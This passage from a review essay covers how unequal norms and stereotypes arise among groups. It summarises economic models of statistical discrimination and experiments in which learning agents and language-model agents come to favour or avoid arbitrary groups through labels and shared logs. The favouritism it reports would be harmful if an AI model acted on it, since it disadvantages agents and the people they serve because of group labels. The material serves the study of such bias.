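O'Connor points out that unequal norms can arise even if agents do not copy their own group, since the agents in Axtell and colleagues' model copy nobody.

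Copying across groups could still undermine a norm, depending on what agents copy. Suppose everyone adopts the rule "demand 30 from dark agents and 70 from light ones". Meetings between the colours then split 70/30, but two dark agents waste 40 and two light agents get nothing, so the rule does badly overall. A rule that also depends on the agent's own colour avoids both problems. A shared guide for AI agents that recorded the customary split for each pair of labels could therefore pass on the norm to both groups at once.

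O'Connor also describes Saunders's finding that learning from one's own group is most stable in games where partners have to act differently, as in division of labour. Unequal bargaining also requires partners to act differently, since one side must demand more and the other less. O'Connor suggests that unequal norms, social categories and learning within groups may stabilise one another.

The table compares the effects of these features on an unequal norm between groups, except where it says otherwise.

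| Feature | Effect on emergence | Effect on persistence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | Allows the norm, though perhaps rarely | Strengthens it; change can take extremely long | Simulation; proof that equality wins in the very long run |
| A few fixed neighbours | Favours equality without tags; with tags, allows different norms in different places | Weakens it where a few mistakes can start a change; sparse contacts between communities protect local norms | Proof for coordination games; simulation of bargaining; experiments with people, without tags |
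| Neighbours who also deal with each other | Favours equality within a group; no such protection between two groups | Protects equality within a group | Simulation without tags; short logical proof for two groups |
| Homophily on a fixed network | No effect on how often the norm arises | Not tested | Simulation |
| Free choice of partners | Produces a mixture of fair and unfair demands | Fewer agents suffer from the norm, but unused demands survive | Simulation |
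| Larger joint gains across groups | Not tested | Strengthens it by making unfair partnerships worth keeping | Short proof from the payoffs |
| Different reputation rules within and between groups | Can produce cooperation that benefits only the majority | Inequality remained in long-run averages | Simulation with learning agents |
| Tags that are hard to read | Weakens it | Weakens it; above one error in six, the 70/30 example fails | Evolutionary model; short proof for the example |
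| Tags that agents can change freely | Prevents a stable unequal norm | Removes the norm as agents switch tags | Short proof from the payoffs |
| Learning only from one's own group | Not required | May strengthen it | Simulation |

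## Beliefs about a group that make themselves true

In the bargaining models, dark and light agents are equally able, and an agent uses a partner's tag only to predict how much the partner will demand. Agents can also use a tag to judge how good a partner is. For example, an agent that hands out parts of a programming job often can't check in advance which agents will do the work well. If it judges each one by its group's record, it practises statistical discrimination. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps first studied this in the early 1970s, and Arrow showed that a low opinion of a group can create the difference that seems to justify it.

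### A model of hiring

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) develops Arrow's idea into a model in which employers assign workers to an ordinary job or a better one. Workers belong to group B or group W. Anyone can do the ordinary job, but only qualified workers can do the better one. Workers can choose to qualify at a cost that varies from person to person but has the same distribution in both groups. An employer sees a worker's group and a signal θ, such as a test score, but not whether the worker is qualified.

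The employer starts with a belief *π* about the share of the worker's group that is qualified. Let φ(θ) be how many times likelier the signal θ is from an unqualified worker than from a qualified one, and let *r* be the employer's gain from a qualified worker divided by its loss from an unqualified one. Giving the worker the better job pays on average if

*r* ≥ φ(θ) × (1 − *π*)/*π*

Higher signals are more likely to come from qualified workers, so the employer sets a threshold *s* and gives the better job to anyone who reaches it. The threshold is higher when *π* is lower.

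Workers decide whether to qualify before they meet an employer, but they know what threshold their group will face. If the better job is worth ω to a worker, the expected benefit of qualifying is

β(*s*) = ω × [*U*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*)]

where *U*(*s*) and *Q*(*s*) are the chances that an unqualified and a qualified worker fall short of the threshold. A worker qualifies if this benefit covers the cost. If *G*(*c*) is the share of workers whose cost is at most *c*, the employer's belief proves correct when

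*π* = *G*(β(*s*(*π*)))

This equation can have several solutions. If employers' belief about group W matches a higher solution and their belief about group B matches a lower one, their experience confirms both beliefs, even though the groups started out identical.

### Two outcomes for identical groups

In a simple version of the model, workers take a test. Qualified workers pass 70% of the time, and unqualified workers fail 80% of the time. All other results are unclear. Suppose the better job is worth 70 to a worker, and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly from 0 to 100. An employer gains 2 from a qualified worker in the better job and loses 3 from an unqualified one.

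Employers give the better job to people who pass and not to people who fail. Giving it to someone with an unclear result benefits the employer only if more than half of that person's group is qualified. Suppose employers give the better job to people with unclear results if they belong to group W, but not if they belong to group B.

| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the better job if qualified | 100% | 70% |
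| Chance of the better job if unqualified | 20% | 0% |
| Expected benefit of qualifying | 56 | 49 |
| Share of the group that qualifies | **56%** | **49%** |
| Employer's average payoff from promoting a worker with an unclear result | +0.28 | −0.05 |
| Share of the group that gets the better job | 65% | 34% |

Employers are right to treat unclear results differently for the two groups, because 56% is above the break-even point and 49% is below it. A gap of 7 percentage points in qualifications becomes a gap of about 30 points in who gets the better job. B workers were no less able to begin with, since they would qualify just as often if employers treated them like W workers.

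This fits the definition of lock-in. A B worker whose cost of qualifying is between 49 and 56 would lose by doing so. A single employer that gave B workers the benefit of the doubt would lose money and hardly change those workers' incentives, because they don't know which employer they will meet.

Unlike a 70/30 norm, the arrangement benefits nobody. Employers average 0.86 per W worker and 0.69 per B worker, so they would also gain if B moved to the better outcome. B's position doesn't affect W workers, because employers can place as many workers in the better job as they want.

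Applying the model to AI agents is an inference. A copy of a language model usually can't decide to become more skilled, but its operator can pay for a stronger model, better tools or more computing time. The operator has less reason to pay for these if other agents give its agent only easy work because of the tag.

### When a quota works and when it backfires

A regulator might require employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. Coate and Loury show that this rule can remove employers' low opinion of group B, but can also preserve it or make it worse.

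Suppose W makes up 95% of workers in the example above. The cheapest way for employers to comply is to treat W workers as before and promote more B workers, including everyone with an unclear result and some who fail. Promoting everyone with an unclear result gives B workers more reason to qualify, because those who do are no longer at risk of being passed over, but promoting some who fail gives them less reason, because they may get the job without qualifying.

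Here the second effect is stronger. Employers at first have to promote about 14% of the B workers who fail. That lowers the share of B that qualifies from 49% to 48%, so employers have to promote more of those who fail, and even fewer workers qualify. The process settles with 44% of B qualified and employers promoting about 21% of those who fail. Both groups now get the better job equally often, but employers correctly believe that B workers are less likely to be qualified than they were before the quota. If the regulator lifts the quota, employers go back to rejecting B workers with unclear results.

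Small changes to the payoffs reverse the outcome. Suppose the better job is worth 60 instead of 70, and employers gain 2.6 from a qualified worker instead of 2. Without a quota, 48% of W and 42% of B can qualify, and the break-even point is about 43.5%. Under the quota, the share of B that qualifies passes the break-even point after two rounds of adjustment and keeps rising towards 48%. If the regulator then lifted the quota, employers would still give B workers the benefit of the doubt.

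Coate and Loury's rule of thumb is that a quota will work if the test reveals little about who is qualified, or if qualifying would be a poor investment for the average worker even with the strongest incentives. The average cost of qualifying is 50 in both examples. The greatest possible benefit is 56 in the first and 48 in the second, so only the second meets the investment condition.

Requiring employers to ignore the tag would give both groups the same incentives. Coate and Loury set this option aside because a regulator can't see everything an employer knew when deciding. They suggest that rewarding workers directly for reaching the better job would be more reliable than a quota.

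### Avoidance after a bad start

In Coate and Loury's model, employers are right that fewer B workers are qualified. A false belief can also last if the agent holding it stops collecting evidence. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argue in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that this can lead people to believe that equal groups differ, even if each choice they make is reasonable given what they have seen.

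Suppose Blue and Gold agents both do a job well 90% of the time. A new agent tries one agent from each group, and from then on picks the group with the better success rate so far. In 9% of cases, the Blue agent fails and the Gold agent succeeds. Blue's observed success rate is then zero, and Gold's can fall but never reach zero, so the new agent never tries Blue again. In another 9% of cases, the same thing happens to Gold. An agent that overrates a group discovers the mistake because it keeps choosing that group, but an agent that underrates a group may stop choosing it and never find out.

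If many agents learn separately, some will avoid Blue and others Gold, so the groups may do equally well overall. But a single failure could lead all the agents to avoid Blue if they share one log.

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models with a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The model advises the mayor of a fictional city whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model fills one job, such as doctor or janitor, from four applicants, one per village. It then learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

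Wu and colleagues measured how concentrated each village's hires were in particular types of job, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over four types) to 2 (all in one type). Random hiring scored 0.25, people scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Within each model family, newer and larger models separated the villages more, though the study's newest models date from 2025.

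The villages generally ended up in different jobs in different runs, so most of the pattern came from early results rather than the names. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. When it answered without reasoning first, it scored 1.79, but its assignments varied much less between runs, so associations with the names may explain some of that score.

Bad experiences are probably not the main cause here, because nine in ten hires succeeded. A model that had hired a successful Tufa doctor could keep hiring Tufa doctors and lose nothing. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, models tried more combinations and usually separated the villages less. Making the models' choices more random had little effect. Asking them to be fair sometimes helped, but much less than a bonus for variety, which shrank each time a model hired from the same village for the same type of job. With the bonus,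 almost every model separated the villages less than random hiring would.

### Older experiments with learning agents

Before researchers ran such tests on language models, they studied similar effects in agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, six players paired up to row boats across a river and collect apples. A boat moved quickly only if both rowers paddled. Some players always flailed instead, which was slow and made a paddling partner lose reward. Each player was purple or teal and had a badge that identified it for the whole episode.

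Each learner trained with a community of 20 pre-trained players, ten of whom paddled. The researchers varied how many of the paddlers were purple, from none to all ten. They then tested the learner with new players whose colour had nothing to do with how they rowed. A discrimination index compared how much the learner's choice of partner depended on colour with how much it depended on behaviour. Choosing at random would usually score between −10 and 10, and choosing only by colour would score between 28 and 48.

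Learners from heavily biased communities still chose by colour, some of them almost as strictly as possible. The stronger the link between colour and rowing had been in training, the more they discriminated. Memory and repeated contact helped. In episodes with eight races, the average for learners with memory fell from 6.8 in the first race to 4.6 in the last, while the average for those without memory rose from 8.7 to 13.2. In episodes with only two races, learners with memory still averaged 14.1 in the second race, and those without it averaged 21.4.

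Agents would have earned higher payoffs by judging individuals. In the accompanying theoretical model, if half the players of an agent's preferred colour cooperate, an agent that always cooperates and chooses partners only by colour earns an average of 12 over eight rounds, while one that also leaves bad partners earns 21. Even the learners with memory behaved more like the first agent.

Colour was informative during training, so this experiment shows how a belief can persist after the basis for it is gone, but not how one arises between equal groups. The other players had also stopped learning, so a learner's prejudice could not change their behaviour, whereas in Coate and Loury's model an employer's prejudice changes how workers behave.

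Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) removed that initial link in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*. They trained eight red and eight blue agents that began with random neural networks and no knowledge of the world. The agents collected coloured resources, then paired up and earned more if they had collected similar resources. An agent's own colour had no effect on rewards. Some episodes included agents of only one colour, while others had mixed groups, typically six of one colour and two of the other.

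To measure bias, the researchers regularly placed a copy of each agent in front of one red and one blue partner and recorded which it approached. Agents soon came to prefer their own colour, because they had learned from more rewarding meetings with it. With enough contact the preference faded, but it took longer to unlearn than to acquire. It was weaker when the groups mixed more or the two colours were more alike. It was strongest when a wall let the groups see each other but not interact, and it disappeared when the layout made agents deal mostly with the other colour.

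Unfamiliarity also made agents more likely to blame a whole group for one member's behaviour. In another version, one agent of each colour froze its partner for longer than usual. When the extra delay was moderate, agents learned to avoid the offending agent in their own group more reliably than the one in the other group. Populations where this gap was larger also tended to have a stronger colour bias.

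Köster and colleagues prevented agents from permanently avoiding the other colour, which is why the bias could fade. Agents that choose their own partners might never have enough contact with the other group to lose their bias. The bias was also symmetrical, with each colour preferring itself, so it did not put either group in a worse role.

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), by contrast, built bias into some of the learning agents in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, so that these agents reacted differently to messages from their own group than to messages from the other. Depending on how strong and common this bias was, the population could divide along group lines or into two camps unrelated to the group labels.

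### An expectation that outlived its basis

In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose behaviour could change in response to what others expected of them. The agents gathered wood or stone and sold it to a market run by another learning agent. A sale went through only if the market correctly guessed what the agent was selling. Each agent had its own identity code, so the market could learn each agent's skills. When the codes carried no group label, the market predicted 95% of the time that an agent would sell the resource it was good at gathering.

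The researchers then added group labels to the codes. In a typical group, half the agents were skilled at gathering wood, a quarter at gathering stone, and a quarter at building. The market learned the groups' main skills faster than it learned about individuals, so it expected wood from most members of such a group. Agents skilled at gathering stone began to bring wood as well, which strengthened the market's expectation. These agents earned less than similar agents had without labels, while agents with the group's main skill earned more. The effect was stronger in larger populations, where learning about individuals takes longer.

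Next, Gelpí and colleagues replaced the agents, a fifth at a time, with new ones whose skills had nothing to do with their labels. The stereotyped behaviour grew stronger. After replacing all the agents, they also replaced the market, and the new one learned the old expectation from how the agents behaved.

When 447 people played one side of the game against recorded behaviour from the simulation, they responded similarly. Those who played agents increasingly sold what the market expected. After all the original agents had gone, those who played the market overestimated the share of a group's members who had its supposed skill by an average of 19 percentage points. When asked, 41% of participants called the world they had seen fair and 13% called it unfair.

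### Telling a belief from a bargaining norm

All of these processes can leave one group worse off, so the gap alone is not enough to identify the cause. An observer with access to the agents could look for the cause by running some tests based on the models.

| Test | False belief from too little contact | Belief that changes the group | Bargaining norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make agents choose partners at random for a short time | The avoided group does as well as the other, and the belief weakens | The group does worse, and the belief survives | The group still accepts less, and the norm survives |
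| Give agents reliable evidence of one partner's ability | They treat that partner like any other | They treat that partner like any other | That partner still gets the smaller share |
| Replace a decision-maker with one that has no memories | It may form no bias, or one against another group | It learns the same belief | It learns the same norm |
| Check whether the decision-makers profit | They gain nothing from the bias | They lose | They gain |

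The random trial has to be short. If it continued, workers in Coate and Loury's model would learn that qualifying no longer affected their chances, and would stop trying to qualify.

The clearest difference between the two kinds of belief and a bargaining norm is that evidence of ability can overcome the beliefs but not the norm. An employer has no reason to consider a worker's group once the worker has passed the test. In the bargaining model, a dark agent already knows that light agents are as able as dark ones. It demands 70 because it expects them to ask for 30.

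Gelpí and colleagues' market falls between these cases. It began with an accurate belief about skills, but an agent gained nothing by offering stone when the market expected wood. Proof that the agent was good at gathering stone would have helped only if both the agent and the market had switched to stone. By the time the researchers had replaced all the original agents, the labels were no longer related to skill, and the old belief persisted only as a convention.

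## What language-model agents do with arbitrary group labels

Agents in the bargaining models have no preference for their own colour. Language models might start with one, because developers train them on human writing and people readily favour their own group. In the 1971 minimal-group experiment, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted people into two groups by something trivial, such as which of two abstract painters they liked, and asked them to divide rewards between anonymous members of each. People gave more to their own group, and Tajfel and Turner (1979) concluded that discrimination between groups does not require an open or organised conflict.

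Lee, who ran the simulation with Kappa and Tilon agents, also gave language models a one-shot version of this task. Caticha and colleagues report that arbitrary groups produced the same effect as in people. But results from a single decision can depend on which replies a researcher counts. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B refused to make the allocation in 23.8% of trials when it had no assigned personality, and in only about 2% when it had one. Dropping the refusals leaves only the replies in which the model agreed to divide points by group.

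### Twenty agents over 500 turns

Lee's longer simulation shows how a small bias accumulates over repeated meetings. On each turn, one agent met a random partner and chose one of six actions: compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. A compliment raised each agent's trust in the other by 0.15, and cooperation raised it by 0.20. Staying neutral changed nothing, and criticism lowered trust by 0.15.

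Lee used six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and ran each one 20 times under each condition. The table shows how much more agents trusted their own group than the other after 500 turns, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Only the pair's own labels visible | Labels visible, cooperation limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
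| Qwen3 | −0.003 | **0.100** | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | **0.046** | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Mistral | −0.003 | **0.038** | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| LLaMA | −0.002 | **0.033** | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Gemma | −0.006 | **0.033** | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| OLMo | −0.005 | **0.014** | 0.004 | 0.000 |

In the hidden condition, agents could see their own label but not their partner's, and no bias appeared. When agents could see both labels, all six models showed bias. Listing every agent's label next to its trust score made the bias stronger, but seeing only the labels of the two agents in the meeting was enough to produce some bias. Scarcity did not increase the bias, which stayed about the same or shrank when agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their own turns.

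The program chose the agents' partners, so agents could not avoid the other group and could only treat its members differently. Agents running Qwen3 complimented their own group 15 percentage points more often than the other group and cooperated with their own group 16 points more often. They gave the other group neutral replies 30 points more often. For example, one Kappa agent gave a Tilon agent a neutral greeting and on the next turn complimented another Kappa agent, although it trusted both equally.

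Criticism and gossip did not become more common when the labels were visible. With LLaMA, no action's overall share changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. The bias appears only in counts that also record who received each action.

With Falcon, showing agents the group labels lowered trust between groups without raising trust within them. Average trust between groups fell from 0.672 to 0.624, while average trust within groups stayed at 0.670.

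Models sometimes cited the labels as a reason for their actions. In a repeat of the experiment, between 7% and 31% of their stated reasons named a group when the labels were visible, compared with about 1% or less when the labels were hidden. One Qwen3 agent explained a neutral reply by saying that the two agents came from "rival groups", though its instructions did not mention a rivalry.

Lee also told the agents that the groups were competing and that sticking together could benefit them. If the bias came from following instructions, this should have increased it. The bias fell in four of the six models and rose slightly in the other two. LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma agents responded by complimenting almost everyone, so they could not treat the groups very differently.

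Del Giudice and colleagues found the same contrast between visible and hidden labels in their voting games, where agents had nothing to divide. Factions formed in all 24 setups where agents could see model names, whether true or shuffled, and in none of the 12 where they couldn't. In tasks that required agreement, visible labels also cut the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

### How the rules produce the trust gap

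The trust gap in Lee's simulation depends on the program's rules as well as the agents' choices. Every turn, the program included the agent's current trust scores in the prompt. A high score could therefore encourage a friendly action, which raised the score further.

The average difference per meeting is large enough to explain the final gap without that feedback. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair met about 2.6 times in 500 turns. With Qwen3, a meeting within a group raised trust by an average of 0.054 more than a meeting between groups. Over 2.6 meetings that comes to 0.14, which is more than the 0.10 that Lee measured. For Falcon, the same calculation gives about 0.055, close to the measured 0.046. These averages give no evidence that the agents became more biased as the scores diverged.

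Trust also had an upper limit of 1, which probably explains why the measured gaps are smaller than the sums. Four compliments raise a pair's trust from 0.5 to the limit, and about 85% of LLaMA's actions were compliments.

Because of that limit, the simulation doesn't show a permanent gap. Lee notes that the gap was still growing at turn 500 and expects it to be larger in longer runs. But under these rules only criticism and gossip lower trust, and both were rare. If agents kept complimenting the other group, even if a little less often than their own, every pair would eventually reach the limit and the gap would close. The disadvantaged pairs would reach it later, which could still hurt them considerably in a system that gives work to the most trusted agents first.

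Real systems may keep trust scores that fade or have no ceiling. But the general idea that pleasant exchanges build trust has some support outside Lee's program. Caticha and colleagues asked a language model how reliable another speaker was, before and after that speaker agreed or disagreed with it. In 86% of 712 tests, the model's judgement moved in the direction predicted by their learning theory, in which agreement builds trust.

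For Falcon, Lee also reports average trust for each group, and Kappa and Tilon were level. These averages cover 20 runs, so individual runs could still have been unequal, with Kappa ahead in some and Tilon in others.

### Favouritism when giving has a cost

In Lee's simulation, labels and shared history build up together. Chen separated the two in about 4,400 small societies of agents running on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. After ten rounds, each agent made several separate divisions, with or without the log of past rounds and with the labels visible or hidden.

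Chen's most important change was to let agents keep points. In every earlier minimal-group study of language models that Chen could find, agents lost nothing by giving points away. Chen ran versions with and without the option to keep points, and measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to a member of its own group minus those it gave to a member of the other group. A score of 10 means the agent gave everything to its own group.

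| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving has a cost | Added by history, giving is free | Added by history, giving has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
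| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When GPT-5.6 Terra lost nothing by giving, the label alone led it to give nearly everything to its own group, so history could add almost no further favouritism. When giving meant a loss, the label's effect fell sharply and history became the main source of favouritism.

Some of the label's effect came from small details of the free task. In one test, between 54% and 58% of replies gave all ten points to one side. Deleting a sentence that reminded agents they would receive nothing either way cut that share to 25%, and letting agents keep points cut it to zero.

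The scores somewhat exaggerate the contrast between label and history because they also depend on how generous agents are. Without a log, most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. An agent that keeps 7 has only 3 to give, so it can't favour its own group by more than 3. With a log, agents kept fewer than 3 and so had more points to divide unfairly. A label that moves only 2 points may still have a large effect on how an agent divides what it gives.

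Labels can also matter indirectly. In most of Chen's experiments, the ten opening rounds used the free version of the task, where many models respond strongly to a bare label. The logs filled with their favouritism and then influenced decisions that had a cost. A label might therefore start a pattern that it is too weak to sustain by itself.

GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra came close to their maximum bias after only two rounds, or about six entries in the log. Other models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, were still becoming more biased after ten rounds. The wording of the task mattered for weaker models. A plain-prose version removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1-mini entirely, while nine stronger models showed the effect under all four wordings that Chen tried.

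### Strangers and new names

A log of dealings with particular agents also changed how agents treated strangers. Chen added two strangers, one from each group, and the log recorded only that they had joined and had not yet dealt with anyone. With GPT-4.1-mini, the log added 3.5 points of favouritism towards the stranger from the agent's own group, almost as much as the 3.8 it added between familiar agents. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models extended their favouritism to strangers. A newly deployed agent could therefore be disadvantaged by dealings that took place before it arrived.

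Agents still favoured their own group when the labels were hidden at the moment of deciding, because they could recognise names from a log that showed each agent's group. When Chen gave the same two candidates new names and left the log unchanged, favouritism dropped to about zero on 14 of 15 models. New names made no difference on 11 of them when the labels stayed visible.

Chen presents this as a correction to Lee's description of a bias that standard audits miss, but Lee meant audits that count actions without looking at who received them. Their results on hidden labels agree. In Lee's hidden condition, agents had never seen their partners' labels, so they could not connect names with groups, and they showed no bias. Chen's agents had already learned the connection before the labels disappeared.

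### What agents do after different histories

To find out what agents were learning from their logs, Chen wrote the logs instead of letting the agents produce them. In one version each group favoured itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy to the agent, and the candidate from the other group had always been generous. Agents then made a costly division with the group labels hidden but the names visible.

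| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | **0.8** | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |
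| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |

Agents mostly did what they had seen their group do. After an even history they split almost evenly, and after a reversed one every model favoured the other group. Chen points out that a model repeating what it had learned in training about minimal groups would not follow the history in this way.

The last three models in the table split points evenly when they played the opening rounds themselves. GPT-6 Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points when its log described two groups that each favoured themselves. This favouritism was 5.0 points when the log showed only the other agents' allocations from that history, and 0.2 points when it showed only Astra's own. Astra had seen only even splits when playing with copies of itself, because every copy began with one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way.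 An agent running on either model would probably pick up favouritism from less even-handed partners, although Chen tested live groups of only one model at a time.

By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 hardly copied favouritism towards its own group, but it did copy favouritism towards the other group and repaid generous outsiders.

The last column shows which models let an individual's record outweigh the group's. The eleven stronger OpenAI models preferred the generous outsider, and the four smallest preferred the stingy member of their own group. When Chen made the labels visible in this test, some mid-sized models moved back towards favouring their own group. A light agent that tries to escape a bad norm by building a good personal record might therefore succeed with the strongest models and fail with weaker ones, especially where its tag is visible.

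One conspicuous act did not change how agents treated a whole group. If a member of their group was caught cheating, agents gave that member almost nothing, but on 14 of 15 models their treatment of the other members changed by at most a point. When a winner shared a prize with the group, agents became more generous only towards the winner, although Chen had expected them to become more generous towards all the group's members.

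### Betrayal and repair

Chen also tested what happens when an agent's own group turns on it. For five rounds, two named members of the group targeted the agent while the rest went along. On 12 of 15 models, the agent then gave much less to members who had taken no part. It mostly kept 8 or 9 of its ten points instead of switching its support to the other group.

Chen tried three ways to repair the damage. The two offenders could apologise or return the points, or the rest of the group could publicly reprimand them. All three helped, and on 14 of 15 models the reprimand helped most. With GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the agent's own group fifteen rounds later was 2.3 if nobody did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points, and 9.3 after a reprimand. On the stronger models, the victim still gave the offenders themselves almost nothing.

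This order makes sense if agents take their cue from the group's usual behaviour. A reprimand by everyone else shows the victim that the group does not normally act this way, whereas an apology gives information about only two agents. But the reprimand restores loyalty to the group rather than fairness, and in these experiments a successful repair brought back unequal treatment of the other group.

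### Wealth and changing groups

An early lead often grows in the bargaining models, but in Chen's experiment it usually shrank when agents could see how rich everyone was. Chen set up three groups of four agents that started out rich, middling and poor, and printed each agent's wealth beside its name. Over ten rounds, the poor group gained more than the rich group with 11 of 15 language models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the poor group gained 123 points more.

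Rich agents favoured their own group much less than poor agents favoured theirs. With GPT-4.1, the favouritism scores were 1.2 for the rich, 2.8 for the middle group and 5.5 for the poor. When Chen hid the wealth figures, these differences disappeared and favouritism increased overall. With GPT-4.1-mini, the favouritism score was 6.7 with wealth hidden and 4.0 with wealth shown. Deployed agents may well not know their partners' wealth, in which case the hidden-wealth version is the better guide.

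Agents could also change groups for free and keep their wealth, but hardly any did. On eight models no agent switched, and on six more at most 10% did. Members of the poor group also rarely switched, usually explaining that their own group had supported them. Their staying matters because a 70/30 norm collapses if members of the lower group adopt the other tag whenever they can.

A poor agent may have been sensible to stay in its group. On the stronger models, group members gave about 9 points to an established member and about 1 to a newcomer, so joining a rich group would have brought it little at first. Invitations led more agents to move on weaker models. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o agents moved, but almost no GPT-5.4 or o3 agents did. On nearly every model, agents that had moved favoured strangers with their new label over strangers with their old one.

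Agents' statements about leaving did not reliably predict what they did. When the other group persecuted them and a neutral third group was available, GPT-4.1 and Astra agents never said they would leave. When they were given a real option to move, all of them took it, even though it meant losing 3 points.

### Small groups in Chen's experiment

History affected members of small groups more. In a society of GPT-4.1-mini agents split into groups of three and nine, it added 5.8 points of favouritism among the three and 4.3 among the nine. The effect was also stronger in smaller societies, and Chen suggests this is because more names make it harder for agents to work out who belongs to which group. That could also explain the difference between the two groups, since a member of the group of three has only two others to remember.

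Stronger favouritism within a minority does not put it at a disadvantage, and the design of Chen's rounds gave minorities an advantage. Every agent had to choose between one member of its own group and one of the other, so each of the three minority members appeared, on average, in many more decisions than each of the nine majority members. If everyone gives 8 points to their own group and 2 to the other, a minority member receives an average of 14 points per round and a majority member fewer than 9. With random partners, the minority would lose this advantage and would mostly meet agents who favour the majority.

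### Group loyalty or imitation

Lee argues that favouritism arises because language models have absorbed the social dynamics of group identity from human text, and a visible label activates those dynamics. Chen argues that it arises because agents conform to the behaviour they have observed and use labels to work out whom it applies to.

Loyalty to one's own group does not easily explain Chen's results with reversed histories. But imitation does not explain why a label alone affected agents with no history, or why Lee's agents began to treat the groups differently after starting with equal trust in everyone.

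Group labels can also influence whom a model imitates, at least when it answers without reasoning. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve open-weight models a question along with seven identical wrong answers from other participants. Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. They switched 16.4% of the time if the seven shared their arbitrary colour label, and 4.2% if the seven had the other colour. Labels changed people's answers much more in a similar experiment from 1990, where the rate went from 32% to 58% with their own group and to 8% with the other. When Soffer and colleagues let the models reason before answering, most of the difference disappeared. The models then switched 8.0% of the time with their own colour, 4.8% with the other, and 6.7% without labels.

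The two explanations lead to different expectations about lock-in. If favouritism comes from loyalty, it should return whenever agents can see labels, even after an operator erases every log and replaces every agent. A norm that favours one group should also be harder to establish, since loyal members of the disadvantaged group would resist giving the other group more. The likely result is that each group favours its own members, which hurts whichever group has fewer members or less to share.

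If favouritism comes from imitation, a population that starts fairly should stay fair, and erasing the logs might be enough to end an unfair pattern. But agents that have watched their own group favour the other group will do the same, so the lower group may help to maintain its own disadvantage, even when it gains nothing by giving way. Claude Opus 5.5's reluctance to favour its own group would not fully prevent this. In an unequal population, Opus agents in the upper group might treat both groups nearly alike, while those in the lower group kept giving more to the upper group.

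In Chen's logs, each group behaved the same way in every round, so the logs don't show how many contrary examples it would take to change an imitator's behaviour. In the bargaining models, that number determines how long a norm lasts.

In Lee's experiment and in Chen's, one agent decided how to treat another, and the recipient could not refuse or make a claim of its own. The deciding agent could therefore be as fair or unfair as it liked without risking a failed deal. In the Nash demand game, by contrast, a light agent could learn from failed deals to ask for 30, whatever its loyalties.

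A variation on Chen's method could distinguish imitating one's own group from learning the best reply to opponents. Researchers could take a population with a settled 70/30 norm and give one light agent a log in which other light agents always ask for half and dark agents always demand 70. An agent that imitates its group would ask for half and get nothing, while one that makes the best reply to its opponents would ask for 30.

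## How shared conventions and rankings form among language models

In the naming game, a standard test of how conventions form, two agents choose at the same time and succeed only if their choices match. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with 24 language-model agents. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the letters chosen and the results in its last five meetings.

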